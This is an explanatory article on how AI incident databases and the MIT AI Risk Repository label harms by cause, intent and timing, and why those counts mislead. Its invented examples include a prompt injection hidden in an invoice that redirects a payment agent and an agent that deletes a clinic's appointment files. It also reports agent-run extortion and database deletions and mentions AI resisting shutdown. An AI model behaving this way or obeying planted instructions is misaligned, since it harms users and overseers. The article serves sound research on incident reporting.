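# Classifying AI Incidents by Who Caused Them and Whether Harm Was Intended

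## What incident databases record and why cause is hard to code

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or nearly does. Examples include a car on autopilot driving under a truck, a lawyer filing a brief with invented court rulings, and a swindler cloning a woman's voice to ask her parents for money over the phone. Several organisations collect such events in public databases. Two of the main ones are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC repository, which also covers controversies over algorithms and automation. In June 2026, the AIID held 1,505 records and AIAAIC held 2,249, according to copies taken for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

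Researchers label such records to count them. Two of the labels describe cause by recording whether a human or an AI system brought about the harm and whether the harm was intentional. These labels seem easy to assign for the truck and the cloned voice. They are much harder to assign when a person sets a harmful goal and an AI system then carries out most of the steps, as in the extortion and espionage campaigns that people ran through an AI agent in 2025.

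*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an incident as of July 2025. AIID editors accept any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The OECD uses "incident" for harm that happened and, in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent laws tend to cover narrower categories of serious harm. The AIID's definition matters most for statistics on cause, because researchers have labelled AIID records using the MIT AI Risk Repository's cause labels, which Sidhu and colleagues call perhaps the most prominent set.

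### From news story to labelled record

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain how an editor turns a news story into an entry. They distinguish reports from records. A report is a single source document, such as a news story, a court filing or a company's own disclosure. A record (the AIID's term is "incident ID") is the editors' short account of the event, and it can have any number of reports attached. If a local paper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later opens an inquiry, the regulator's notice becomes another report on the same record.

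An event must pass a but-for test to be recorded. The editor excludes it if this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only cause, or even the main one. A swindler's use of a deepfake on a victim qualifies even though the software did exactly what its makers designed it to do. A record therefore establishes that AI reportedly made a difference, but doesn't settle the other questions about what caused the harm.

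The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the systems involved. "Deployer" covers whoever selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system, so a law firm and an attacker can both be listed as deployers. None of these fields is reserved for the person who intended the harm. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave their own interpretation of intent out of the description. This is fair to people whom a newspaper has only accused, but anyone who labels a record from its description alone may have little evidence of motive.

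How much one record covers also varies. Editors may enter a whole campaign as one incident if the same actors pursued one objective with the same tools. They may add a separate record for one attack within it if that attack has a date, victim or consequence that people will want to look up. The same operation can therefore count once or several times.

Category labels are added after an incident is recorded, mostly by other people. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three sets: one on types of harm from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), one on technical failures called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), and one from MIT. The MIT set includes an entity label, for whether a human, an AI system or something else appears as the main cause, and an intent label, for whether the outcome was expected or unexpected in the pursuit of a goal.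 The contributors, not the database, are responsible for their labels. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 records, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. In 2026 Sidhu and colleagues still found no set that covered the full database.

### Why reports are a poor guide to cause

Journalists report what went wrong but seldom how. If an agent deletes a company's database, the fault may lie with a careless model, with the person who gave it too much access, or with a task that it misread, and it is often impossible to tell which from a news story. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) checked 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source available to the researchers, using AI models for most of the checking. It confirmed 168 as recorded and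 corrected 76, while 2 conflicted with their sources and 7 remained unconfirmed. Most of the corrections were small changes to a number, a date or a model's name. One of the 2 conflicts was about cause. According to a headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error, so anyone labelling the incident from the headline would have recorded the wrong cause.

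Better sources do not always help. Paeth and colleagues point out that the but-for question concerns a hypothetical world without the AI system, so it may be impossible to answer however hard an editor looks. Facts about the real world can also be missing, because companies may not have logged what the system did or somebody may have destroyed the logs.

Some events have several causes. When a report names more than one, Wang, Alam and colleagues choose the one closest to the agent's decision. That rule makes sense for people who want to fix agents, but a criminologist with the same reports might just as reasonably choose the cause closest to whoever profited, and would end up with a different table. Coders who share a rule still disagree. The CSET team repeatedly rewrote its definitions and examples, which reduced the disagreement between annotators but didn't remove it.

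### Four questions inside one label

Some of this disagreement would survive perfect information, because "who caused it?" can mean at least four things:

1. Who wanted the harm?
2. Who chose the steps that led to it?
3. Who carried those steps out?
4. Who could have stopped them?

With an ordinary tool, the same person is usually the answer to the first three questions. A forger using an image editor wants the fake, decides how to make it, and makes it. When an AI agent is involved, the answers can differ.

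An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools to complete a task, such as running commands, sending email or moving money. Definitions differ on how much human involvement they allow. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* requires only "a degree of autonomy". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition, which is awkward for coding incidents because calling a system an agent would already imply how much a person was involved. AIID editors apply the "AI agent systems" tag when the evidence shows consequential action over several steps, regardless of what the vendor calls the product.

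Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out steps without a person deciding each one. It does not indicate who wanted the result. Wang, Zhu and colleagues treat it as the amount of work an agent does between one point of human involvement and the next, which depends on both the model and how someone set up the agent. They classified 453 of 695 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high. On the 139 incidents that two of them coded separately, agreement on autonomy had a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

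Coders can therefore answer at least this question about autonomy consistently from public reports when it is asked on its own with only two possible answers. But the two categories are coarse. Cases where the user approves a plan in advance and cases where the user sees only a summary afterwards both count as high autonomy, although in the first the user had a chance to prevent the harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AIID's basic record has no field for autonomy, although the optional CSET labels include a judgment of it.

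High autonomy is also different from loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves that term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that works unattended all night is highly autonomous, but its owner may still be able to switch it off at any time.

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Calling an incident misuse identifies who intended the harm, but not how much of the work that person left to the system. An incident can therefore involve a great deal of both misuse and autonomy.

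Cause labels tend to omit who could have stopped the harm. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 60 incidents in which a failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to halt it before it took effect, and 54 of those involved high autonomy. These are published cases, so the figures don't measure how often this happens. In another incident, staff at an Australian telecoms company could see that a bot was sending technicians out by mistake, but it kept sending them while staff tried to stop it. The person who hands over the task, the person who gets hurt and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people.

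### Three patterns

Three kinds of event cause most of the trouble for coders. The examples here are invented.

Delegated harm is harm that a person wants and directs an AI agent to cause, with the agent carrying out many or most of the steps. For example, a swindler might tell an agent to find recently widowed people, write to each of them posing as a life insurer, and collect a "release fee".

Unrequested harm is harm that an agent causes during an ordinary task without anyone asking for it. For example, a clinic receptionist might ask an agent to free space on the office computer, and the agent might delete a large folder that looks unused but contains next month's appointments.

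A hijacked agent works for one person until an outsider plants instructions that redirect it. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. For example, suppose a property manager has an agent that reads and pays invoices. A stranger sends an invoice with an instruction in hidden text to use a new bank account, and the agent pays the stranger.

| | Delegated harm (the fake insurer) | Unrequested harm (the clinic) | Hijacked agent (the invoice) |
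|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the harm? | The swindler, who is the agent's user | Nobody | The stranger, who is not the agent's user |
| Who chose the steps? | The swindler set the goal; the agent chose most of the steps | The agent | The stranger chose the change of account; the agent chose how to pay |
| Who carried them out? | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Who could have stopped them? | The swindler; possibly the agent's developer or the mail provider | The receptionist, had the agent asked first; whoever set its permissions | The property manager, had payments needed approval; possibly the bank |

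The agent carried out the steps in all three cases, so a coder who takes "cause" to mean whoever performed the action will write "AI" for each. A coder who looks for whoever wanted the harm will write "human" for the insurer and the invoice, and will have nobody to name for the clinic. Single-label coding allows each record exactly one value per axis, so neither coder can note the other answer. The intent label also depends on whose goal the coder considers, because the stranger meant the payment to go astray and the property manager did not. If a fraud that a person delegated to an AI is labeled "AI" and "intentional", its record looks the same as one for a system that set out to defraud people by itself.

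### What readers want from the counts

Policy researchers, product developers and members of the public use the AIID. Incident data can help them prevent repeats, notice new risks, judge whether safeguards work and price insurance. Many also want to know whether the growing problem is people misusing AI or AI acting on its own. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development think tank, the official *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include possible loss of control.

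The split matters because the remedies differ. A company can act against swindlers by closing accounts, training its models to refuse and helping the police. None of that would have saved the clinic's appointments, which needed a backup or an agent without permission to delete. In the collection by Wang, Alam and colleagues, 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker. The agent did its task and overlooked an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. Defences against prompt injection would not help in such cases, because they search for planted instructions and there are none. The collection includes only events in which an agent acted through a tool, so its figures can't be applied to AI-assisted crime in general.

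A cause label that merges the four questions can distort the trend. If the same number of scammers send the same number of letters as last year, but now use AI agents to write and send them, a coder who labels incidents by who carried out the steps will report a surge in harm by AI. Readers may then think AI is acting on its own much more often.

Even well-labelled totals include only published incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against treating them as safety rates because the database does not record how much people use each system. They also expect prominent companies and English-language stories to be overrepresented. Kumar and colleagues do not treat the yearly totals in their own catalogue as a trend in risk, because the mix of real attacks, accidents and researchers' demonstrations changes from year to year. Totals also depend on which database is used. Wang, Zhu and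 colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in the title and found only six in both databases.

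## The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy

The entity and intent labels come from a project that catalogues predicted risks. Published lists of AI risks often use one word for different problems or different words for the same one, so researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and several other organisations set out to organise the lists. They gathered them, copied out every risk, and sorted the risks by cause and type of harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026) describes the current collection of 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Each entry is a passage in which an author warns of something that might happen, such as a chatbot leaking private data.

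The MIT AI Risk Repository's Causal Taxonomy sorts causes by entity, intent and timing. Its separate Domain Taxonomy sorts types of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

### From eight pathways to three axes

The team's searches produced 17,288 records. Reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their choices to rank likely matches first, and stopped when further screening seemed unlikely to find more matches. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later suggested another 122, and the team accepted 31 of these. It excluded lists that covered only one industry, place or kind of risk.

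The team developed its categories using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose an existing scheme, code a sample of their material with it, look at what doesn't fit, revise the scheme and repeat. This is faster than creating categories from scratch, but the starting scheme shapes what the researchers notice. For causes, the team started from the scheme in Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which was simple, broad and often cited.

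Yampolskiy wanted to explain how an AI system becomes dangerous. The scheme has eight cells, made by crossing two stages (before and after deployment) with four causes:

- somebody makes the system dangerous on purpose;
- somebody makes it dangerous by mistake;
- something in the environment does it, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory;
- the system changes itself.

Yampolskiy's scheme predates today's agents by years, but it fits the three patterns from the previous section fairly well. "On purpose", after deployment, includes people who order an AI to do something illegal, such as the swindler with the fake-insurer agent, and hackers who take over somebody else's system, such as the stranger with the doctored invoice. The deleted clinic appointments go under "by mistake", whether the agent misread the request or the receptionist phrased it badly. However, Yampolskiy concedes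 that most problems could fit several cells.

In Yampolskiy's scheme, "on purpose" always refers to a person outside the system. A system that changes itself has its own column, with no way to mark the change as deliberate. Slattery and colleagues split Yampolskiy's causes into two axes, one for the source of the risk and one for intent. They initially translated "the system changes itself" as an internal cause with no intent. But separate axes also let coders combine "AI" with "intentional", and the team did so for roughly 8 to 10% of the risks in its April 2025 version. Readers therefore now have to ask whose intent is meant.

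The team revised the scheme three times. Coders replaced "cause" with "actor" because intent and timing also seemed to be causes. Early drafts had separate levels for "both" and "unclear". The coders dropped these during the first two rounds because most clearly described risks fitted one of two main levels, and a single "other" could hold the rest. This makes the scheme simpler but less useful for coding harm that involves AI agents. "Both" would have described delegated harm quite well, and such cases now share a code with risks whose cause is unclear.

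In the third round, an expert objected that "actor" blurred the difference between agents and tools, because people kill with guns but a gun is not an actor. The team changed the word to "entity", which avoids calling a tool an actor, but coders still have no rule for when a tool counts as the cause. Two coders also found the definitions of intent not detailed enough, so the team wrote longer ones.

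### The levels and their shares

The finished taxonomy has three levels on each axis. The shares below come from the April 2025 version and from the version that the journal *Patterns* published in March 2026. They cover only the risks that the team could code, about 86% of the total in both versions.

| Axis | Level | Meaning | 2025 (1,612 risks) | 2026 (1,725 risks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by humans causes the risk | 39% | 38% |
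| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk | 41% | 42% |
| | Other | The risk comes from human-AI interaction, or its cause is ambiguous or unspecified (2026 wording) | 20% | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 34% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% | 35% |
| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear | 31% | about 30% |
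| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before the AI is deployed | 13% | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | 62% | 62% |
| | Other | The risk spans both phases, or its timing is unclear | 25% | 25% |

One coder labelled each risk and took doubtful cases to the team. The coder gave each risk exactly one level per axis, using "other" for a risk that fit two levels. Coders had to follow how the source presented the risk, without inferring intent or adding their own interpretation. For example, they coded the entity as human when an author warned about people using AI improperly, and as AI when an author warned that a model might write abusive text.

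This rule keeps the coders' opinions out of the data, but it makes the labels depend on grammar. Slattery and colleagues give bias as an example. An author may hold a model's designers responsible for its bias and still write "the model generates...", so the coder enters AI. In the 2025 version, AI is the entity for 70% of the risks about unfair discrimination and humans for 15%. The 41% for AI across the whole database is best read as a fact about how authors write. It doesn't measure how much harm AI systems cause, and the team did not try to estimate how likely or severe any risk is.

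That makes it hard to accept Slattery and colleagues' suggestion, in the journal version, that regulators could address the human share through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards. The same team had noted in 2025 that many risks which authors present as being about AI can only be reduced if a human acts differently. The entity label is a poor guide to who that human is.

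The combinations are more informative than the separate totals. The most common one is human, intentional and post-deployment, at 18%, followed by AI, unintentional and post-deployment, at 15%. These lists most often describe people misusing AI or AI malfunctioning. They include deliberate acts by AI systems much less often, which is one reason to be careful about putting agent-run fraud in that category.

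### What changed between versions

The first version, from August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 documents. The team coded AI as the entity for about half of them and humans for about a third, a much wider gap than in 2026, when the shares were 42% and 38%. The most likely reason is that the mix of documents changed. Coders follow their sources, so adding a document that emphasises one kind of risk shifts the totals. For example, after the first version the team added a 2024 list by Marchal and colleagues, and coded every risk from it as human and intentional. The team coded AI as the entity for every risk from a 2024 safety benchmark by the organisation MLCommons.

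Repetition also affects the shares, because the team counts risks per document. Three of its documents are closely related lists by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, so a risk that appears in all three counts three times. These effects are not faults in a map of the literature, but the entity shares can change by several points without any change in what AI systems or their users do.

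The shares hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, but the definition of "other" on the entity axis did. It previously covered risks with another cause or an ambiguous one. The journal version adds risks that arise from "human-AI interaction rather than either agent alone". This change is important for delegated harm, which now arguably has its own level. The share of "other" rose by only one point, so the team probably didn't recode many older risks under the new wording. The project's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, still has the old definition.

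### Whose goal, and which outcome

An outcome counts as intentional if it could be expected from "pursuing a goal", but Slattery and colleagues don't specify whose goal. In their methods, they refer to "an entity pursuing a goal", which may mean the entity on the other axis, but they never state that the two labels must refer to the same party.

The repository's data suggest that the coders interpreted the definition of intent in more than one way. The examples that accompany the definition take the developer's point of view. A risk is intentional if a developer programs a system to deceive, and unintentional if a system picks up a bias from incomplete training data. In subdomain 7.1, which covers AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes, half the risks are coded as intentional, and nearly all of those have AI as the entity. The goal in these cases has to be the system's,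 because a developer who wanted an obedient model would not have expected it to resist being switched off.

The word "expected" causes a different problem, because people often expect results that they don't want. Anybody who trains a large model expects it to use a lot of electricity, yet 69% of the risks about environmental harm are coded as unintentional and only 10% as intentional. In the subdomain on inequality and worse jobs, 41% are coded as intentional and 11% as unintentional, even though an employer who automates a department usually wants lower costs, and the unemployment is a side effect, much like the electricity use. The source documents may describe the two harms differently, but a coder relying only on the definition could label either one intentional or unintentional.

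The table below applies the definitions to the three invented cases from the previous section. A careful coder could defend each label.

| Case | Entity | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated harm (the fake insurer) | **Human:** the swindler used AI improperly. **AI:** the agent picked the victims and wrote to them. **Other:** the fraud arose from the two together. | **Intentional:** the swindler wanted the money, and getting it was the agent's task. |
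| Unrequested harm (the clinic) | **AI:** the agent selected and deleted the folder. **Human:** the receptionist gave a vague instruction and too much access. | **Unintentional:** nobody expected to lose the appointments. **Intentional:** an empty folder was the expected result of the agent's command. |
| Hijacked agent (the invoice) | **Human:** the stranger planted the instruction. **AI:** the agent sent the payment. **Other:** the theft needed both. | **Intentional:** the stranger's goal was to get the money. **Unintentional:** the property manager's goal was to pay a supplier. |

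Coders should agree on intent in the fake insurer case but may well disagree about the entity. There is a good case for "human", because Slattery and colleagues list improper use of AI among the human causes. They give the example of somebody using a language model to write fake news for political gain, which they place under Yampolskiy's "on purpose". But in that example the AI writes text for a person to use, whereas the fake insurer's agent also finds the widowed people, contacts them and collects the fee. This supports "AI", since "a decision or action made by an AI system" describes nearly everything the victims experience. "Other" is defensible under the 2026 wording, but much less so under the older wording on the public page, because what happened isn't ambiguous. Two coders could therefore disagree because they consulted different official definitions. "Human" is the most useful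 of the three labels for counting misuse, but the rules don't require it.

The clinic case is easier, and most coders would probably choose AI and unintentional. The team defines a risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence, so the relevant outcome should be the lost appointments, which nobody expected. There is a weak argument for "intentional", which a coder who focuses on the agent's action might accept because the agent carried out exactly the command it had chosen.

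The invoice can be coded consistently in two ways. A coder who takes the stranger as the entity and uses the stranger's goal writes "human" and "intentional". A coder who asks why the agent paid the wrong account, and uses the property manager's goal, writes "AI" and "unintentional". The team's own coding favours the first approach, since 67% of the risks in subdomain 2.2, on security weaknesses and attacks against AI systems, are human and intentional. It is more worrying if a coder mixes the two, taking the agent as the entity but using the stranger's goal. This gives "AI" and "intentional", the same misleading pair as for a delegated fraud. Coders could avoid this if they had to write down whose goal they were using, but the taxonomy has no field for it.

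### The same division in the domain taxonomy

Two of the Domain Taxonomy's seven domains separate risks in much the same way as the entity axis, although the taxonomy is meant to describe harms and not causes. Domain 4 covers malicious actors and misuse, and domain 7 covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The team built the taxonomy from a 2022 scheme for language models by Weidinger and colleagues, which had a category for malicious uses but none for failures of the system itself. The team added one because these failures were among the most common risks that did not fit the scheme.

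The overlap is clear in the 2025 figures for three subdomains:

| Subdomain | Human | AI | Human and intentional | AI and intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 76% | 15% | 75% | 9% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 9% | 72% | 1% | 49% |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 7% | 91% | 2% | 67% |

(Anyone who matches records by number should check the names as well. On the public page, fraud is 4.2 and cyberattacks are 4.3, while in the journal version it is the other way round.)

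The team had to decide whether to classify harm from autonomous weapons as misuse or AI failure. An early draft gave lethal autonomous weapons their own subdomain in domain 7, next to AI failures, but the final version places them in subdomain 4.2. Slattery and colleagues accept that such a weapon could malfunction and cause unintended harm, but they attribute most of these risks to "purposeful decisions made by humans controlling the weapons". The category therefore depends on the person who chose to use the weapon, even when the machine identifies and attacks the target by itself. This is the closest thing in the taxonomy to a rule for delegated harm, and the same reasoning would put an agent-run fraud under misuse. However, the team states it only for autonomous weapons, in the description of one subdomain, and does not make it a general instruction or extend it to the entity axis.

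Subdomain 7.2 shows the opposite pattern. The team created it late, after noticing that 7.1 mixed what AI systems do with what they are able to do. It is defined to cover abilities, such as hacking, deception and weapons design, that may lead to mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or failure. The subdomain therefore spans domains 4 and 7, yet 91% of its entity labels are AI. The coders were probably following their sources here too, because an author who warns that a model might be able to hack is describing the model, regardless of who might later direct it.

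Suppose a criminal directs an AI agent to break into a company. A coder who thinks first of the criminal will choose subdomain 4.2, and one who thinks first of the agent's hacking ability will choose 7.2. The coder has to pick the single most relevant subdomain, although Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks span several. That choice is likely to influence the entity label too, so agreement between the two labels is weak evidence that either is right. Disagreement can be more useful, because an entity label of "AI" with a domain label of "malicious actors" is a reasonable sign of delegated harm. Researchers looking for such cases could start with incidents that have this combination.

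### From possible risks to events

The team had good reasons to keep the scheme coarse. It had to fit 74 documents whose authors rarely defined "risk", often left intent vague and seldom discussed how people and AI systems cause harm together. Finer categories would have required coders to supply details that the documents lacked. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they may have traded accuracy for clarity and simplicity, and that the human/AI split is a simplification because many risks come from interaction between the two. They offer the taxonomy as a common starting point and encourage others to adapt it. The trade-off seems sensible for comparing risk lists, since a reader can find all the warnings about deliberate misuse in a few minutes and putting a vague warning under "other" does little harm.

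The AI Risk Repository does not test whether outsiders can apply its categories consistently to new risks, but it recommends such a test. Even that test would not show that the categories work for incidents, which differ from risks in ways that affect each axis.

One difference is that a risk scenario can specify an AI system's goal, such as avoiding being switched off, and a coder can accept it as given. For a real event, the coder has to infer the goal from behaviour, logs or a criminal case, and for an AI system it may be unclear whether "goal" means anything beyond the task somebody gave it. The instruction not to infer intent is therefore easy to follow with a risk list, but with a news story it often leaves "other" as the only defensible answer.

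"Other" also means something different for risks than for events. For a risk, it usually means that the author's wording was too loose to classify. For an event, it can mean that facts are missing, that a person and an AI system both contributed, or that the reports contradict each other. An investigation might supply the missing facts, but an event with a joint cause would still be classified as "Other". The taxonomy groups these cases together, although a researcher measuring how common delegated harm is would need to separate them.

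Timing does little to distinguish incidents, because nearly all recorded incidents involve systems already in use and so count as post-deployment. A coder could instead record when the underlying mistake was made, perhaps during training, but the taxonomy defines timing by when the risk occurs.

According to the AI Incident Database, Simon Mylius automatically generated the MIT labels for its records. The database's description, which is marked as provisional, refers to 23 types of harm, one fewer than the current 24.

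The rule to label each risk as its source presents it keeps the original coding orderly, but it is the hardest rule to apply to incidents. Each risk has one source, whereas a record in an incident database can have a dozen, and they may disagree. In the case of the deleted Swedish television season, for instance, a coder who isn't allowed to interpret the sources cannot choose between the headline's account and the broadcaster's.

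## The AI Incident Database and the MIT AI Incident Tracker

Simon Mylius built the tool that applies the MIT categories to incident records while he was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. A language model, rather than a human editor, assigns the labels after reading the reports about an incident. The AIID displays the labels on its records, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a separate site, charts them. The two sites cover different numbers of records and give different totals, so anyone quoting a share of "AI-caused" incidents needs to say which site it came from.

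### From raw reports to a chart

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how the first version worked:

1. The tool gathers all the raw reports attached to a record.
2. It sends them to a language model, at that time the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model summarises the incident, lists the reported harms, and assigns a domain, a subdomain and the causal labels.
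3. In a second request, the model rates how severe each type of harm was.
4. The tool stores a short justification for every decision, along with a confidence rating that reflects whether the reports contained enough information.
5. Dashboards draw on the stored results, and a reader can click through from a chart to the individual incidents.

Because the model reads the full reports, it has more evidence of motive than someone working from the editor's short description. But it also takes in any slant in the journalists' reporting. Mylius found that commentary in the reports contributed to wrong severity ratings, so the second request contains only structured information about the harms. Commentary can still affect the causal labels, because the model assigns them in the first request with the full reports in view. A story headlined "AI hacks 17 companies" may be more likely to get the label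 "AI" than a story about the criminals who ordered the hacking, even if the underlying facts are the same.

In June 2025 Mylius relabelled the whole dataset with a new version of the tool. According to the update notes, *Incident Tracker* (2025), each incident's page also gained a list of ambiguities, a list of alternative interpretations and a diagram of potential causes. The tracker therefore keeps some of the information that single-label coding discards, and a researcher could find another possible label for a doubtful case among the alternative interpretations. The charts of entity and intent still count one value per incident.

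Readers see less on the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its *Incident 1201* covers several schemes, including an extortion campaign run through an AI agent. The entry is labeled human, intentional, and post-deployment under a "Machine-Classified" notice, without the justification beside the labels.

### Which records carry labels

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 incidents in the tracker. The company Arcola AI now runs the pipeline, and the Initiative says it has classified every incident in the AIID.

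The AIID itself displays far fewer labels because not all of the tracker's newer ones have been added to its records. In July 2026 it listed 988 records with MIT labels, about two-thirds of the 1,505 records it held in June. This explains how Sidhu and colleagues could find that nobody had applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the full database while the tracker's team reported complete coverage.

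The missing labels probably belong mostly to recent incidents. The AI Incident Database listed 869 labelled records in May 2025, and the total grew by only 119 in the next fourteen months. Over roughly the same period, its incident ID numbers rose by about 500, from 1116 in June 2025 to 1618 at the end of July 2026, the last number listed in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The database's *Incident 1263*, on an espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, has labels, but *Incident 1680*, in which an outsider used prompt injection against a software company's AI workflow in February 2026, has none. This is a problem for anyone studying agents, because labelled records are becoming scarcer as agent incidents become more common.

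### The published counts

The table gives the AIID's own totals at two dates. At each date, the counts on all three axes add up to the same number of records, so every labelled record has exactly one value on each axis.

| Axis | Label | May 2025 (869 records) | July 2026 (988 records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 490 (56%) | 699 (71%) |
| | Human | 375 (43%) | 281 (28%) |
| | Other | 4 (0.5%) | 8 (0.8%) |
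| Intent | Unintentional | 507 (58%) | 560 (57%) |
| | Intentional | 362 (42%) | 416 (42%) |
| | Other | 0 | 12 (1%) |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 838 (96%) | 958 (97%) |
| | Pre-deployment | 31 (4%) | 22 (2%) |
| | Other | 0 | 8 (0.8%) |

It would be wrong to conclude from the July 2026 figures alone that AI systems cause seven incidents in ten and people fewer than three, or from both columns that AI systems are rapidly taking over from people as the main cause.

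The number of records labelled "human" fell by 94 between the two columns, while the total went up. Adding new incidents can't reduce a count, so at least 94 of the original 375 "human" records, a quarter of them, must have lost that label. The most likely reason is the relabelling of June 2025, between the two dates, when a new version of the software described the same events differently.

The "human" total fell over the same fourteen months, even though records in the domain "malicious actors and misuse" rose from 157 to 283, and those in its subdomain for fraud and scams rose from 105 to 193. More misuse cases should normally bring more "human" labels, so the fall suggests that a fair number of cases of deliberate misuse by people were labeled "AI" in the newer labeling.

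### Why "AI" cannot mean "autonomous"

The July 2026 totals provide stronger evidence about what the label "AI" means. The AIID publishes totals for each label but not for combinations of labels. The totals still set a minimum number of records labeled both "AI" and "intentional".

There are 416 intentional records, and each has the entity label "human", "AI" or "other". At most 281 of them can be "human", because there are only 281 "human" records altogether, and at most 8 can be "other". The rest have to be "AI":

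416 − 281 − 8 = 127

So at least 127 records are labeled both "AI" and intentional, which is 31% of the intentional records and 18% of the "AI" records. The number is exactly 127 only if every "human" record is intentional. Some surely are not, since the definition of "human" includes mistakes such as choosing poor training data, and each unintentional "human" record raises the minimum by one. The number is at most 416. In May 2025 the same calculation gave no minimum, because there were more "human" records (375) than intentional ones (362).

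These 127 records probably don't describe AI systems that set out to do harm by themselves, as they would if "AI" meant that a system had acted autonomously and "intentional" meant that whoever caused the harm had wanted it. None of the database's most common categories fits that description. The largest subdomains are systems that fail to work reliably, with 253 records, and fraud, with 193. AI systems pursuing their own goals against human wishes are not among the five largest.

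Deepfake fraud is a more plausible source. The AIID's definition of the entity label gives "generating harmful content" as an example of a risk that comes from AI, and "improper use of AI systems" as an example of one that comes from humans. A swindler's fake video of a politician endorsing an investment fits both equally well. The intent is obvious, so the model labels the record "intentional", but whether it labels the entity "AI" or "human" depends on which example it gives more weight.

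Misuse probably doesn't account for everything, though. The malicious-actors domain has 283 records, so at least 133 of the 416 intentional records must be in other domains. A company that deliberately scores job applicants with a discriminatory program could be labeled "AI" and "intentional" even though no criminal was involved. The 127 records therefore can't all be assumed to be misuse. Their two labels may describe different parties, and only the stored justifications or a fresh reading of the reports can show who intended what.

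The model labelled both of the 2025 agent-run campaigns, in records 1201 and 1263, "human" and "intentional", so it does not always choose "AI" when a system carried out most of the activity. These labels are more useful for counting misuse, but we can't tell from two records how the model treats less famous cases, where the reports may include little about the person behind the agent.

### The nearly empty "other"

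Only 8 of the 988 records (0.8%) have "other" as the entity, compared with about 20% of the predicted risks in the MIT repository. The gap is wider for intent, where "other" accounts for about 30% of risks but 1% of incidents.

This is partly expected, because a news story usually has a named company, a victim and a culprit, which a vaguely worded risk may lack. But reports also leave out facts, and some harms have joint causes, so it is hard to believe that fewer than 1% of records belong under "other".

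The procedures also differ in how they treat unclear intent. The repository's coders had to label it "other", whereas the tracker's model seems to assign "intentional" or "unintentional" even when those coders would call the evidence unclear. The pipeline records a confidence rating and a list of ambiguities, but the totals count every record equally, however uncertain its label.

The AIID also displays the older definition of "other", which lacks the journal version's clause on human-AI interaction, so nothing in it would lead a model to classify an agent-run fraud as "other". According to Sidhu and colleagues, one of the field's open problems is this kind of mismatch between categories written for possible risks and records of real events.

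### Trends from 2021 to 2025

The tracker groups incidents by year. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports several trends for 2021 to 2025:

- The share of incidents with an intentional cause rose every year.
- The share attributed to humans rather than AI also rose every year.
- Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share each year.
- The share that came from a system's lack of capability or robustness went down.

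Incidents involving systems that generate video, voice or images have risen sharply since 2022 and now make up around half of the total. The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

The increase in deliberate, human-caused incidents is probably due largely to deepfakes. When image and voice generators became cheap, swindlers and propagandists started using them, and journalists wrote about the results. The increase is little evidence about agents either way, because a person who makes a fake video still wants it, plans it and publishes it, as a forger with an image editor does.

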